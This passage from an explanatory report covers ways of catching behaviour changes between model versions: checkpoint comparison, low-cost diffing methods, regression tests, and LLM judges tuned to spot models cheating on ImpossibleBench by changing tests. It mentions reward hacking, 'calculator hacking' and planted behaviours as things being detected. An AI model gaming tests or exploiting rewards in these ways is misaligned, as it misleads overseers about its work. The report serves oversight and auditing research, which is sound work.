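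Five days would probably be enough to confirm a few conspicuous changes, but not to find the cause of each one. About four months passed between when OpenAI first looked at the goblins and when it removed the reward behind them, though the company was not investigating for much of that time. A team can delay a release without knowing the cause of a change, but it needs to know it to be confident of a fix. If the fix requires more training, it produces a new model, and the team has to repeat the comparison.

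Comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, would leave more time for discovery. Anthropic compared checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goodfire's logit amplification revealed a harmful tendency 5% of the way through reinforcement learning. An early finding also narrows the search for a cause, because the developer knows which stage of training to examine.

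The drawback is that every comparison can produce false reports. If each gives ten, a developer who compares 20 checkpoints has 200 to dismiss. The developer can also miss a slow change by comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it. Suppose a behaviour rises steadily from 2% to 4% of responses over 20 checkpoints. Each step adds 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to detect reliably in a sample of a few thousand responses. Comparing each checkpoint with the version already in use would make the accumulated change easier to see.

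Methods that need little compute suit these frequent comparisons. At the suggested settings, running *Diff Mining* on 20 checkpoints would process only 600,000 positions in each model, far fewer than one crosscoder needs. The developer could then train a crosscoder whenever the results looked unusual. It should also train one on the final candidate, even if the earlier comparisons found nothing, because the crosscoder might find a change they missed.

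### Turning a finding into a test

Once a team has confirmed a finding, it can write a regression test and run it on every later version, so the time spent on discovery benefits many updates. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a test written after the first could have checked the next four.

Some tests are simple to write, such as a program that counts the word "goblin" or looks for commands that search a project's history. For behaviour that is harder to define, a developer can give examples to an LLM judge. Zhong and colleagues spent less than ten minutes choosing six examples of cheating that Hodoscope had found on ImpossibleBench. They added these to four judges' existing instructions, which were to look for cheating and never accept changes to the tests. The table shows each judge's AUC for telling cheating records from honest ones.

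| Judge | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with high reasoning effort | 0.967 | 0.926 |

The examples helped the two weaker judges, by up to 6.5 percentage points, but made the best one, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest records, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on those forms of cheating and overlook others. A developer should therefore check that a discovery improves the judge before adding the discovery to the judge's instructions.

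Automated agents can also write complete tests. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents one that designs and runs a test from a description of a behaviour. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A developer who has just compared two versions of a model can check a new test in the same way, by seeing whether it distinguishes the version with the changed behaviour from the version without it.

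Even a test that passes this check can fail on later versions, as OpenAI found when it forecast the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. Testing for rare behaviour still requires a large sample, unless the discovery also shows where to look, as it did when the goblins were linked to the Nerdy personality.
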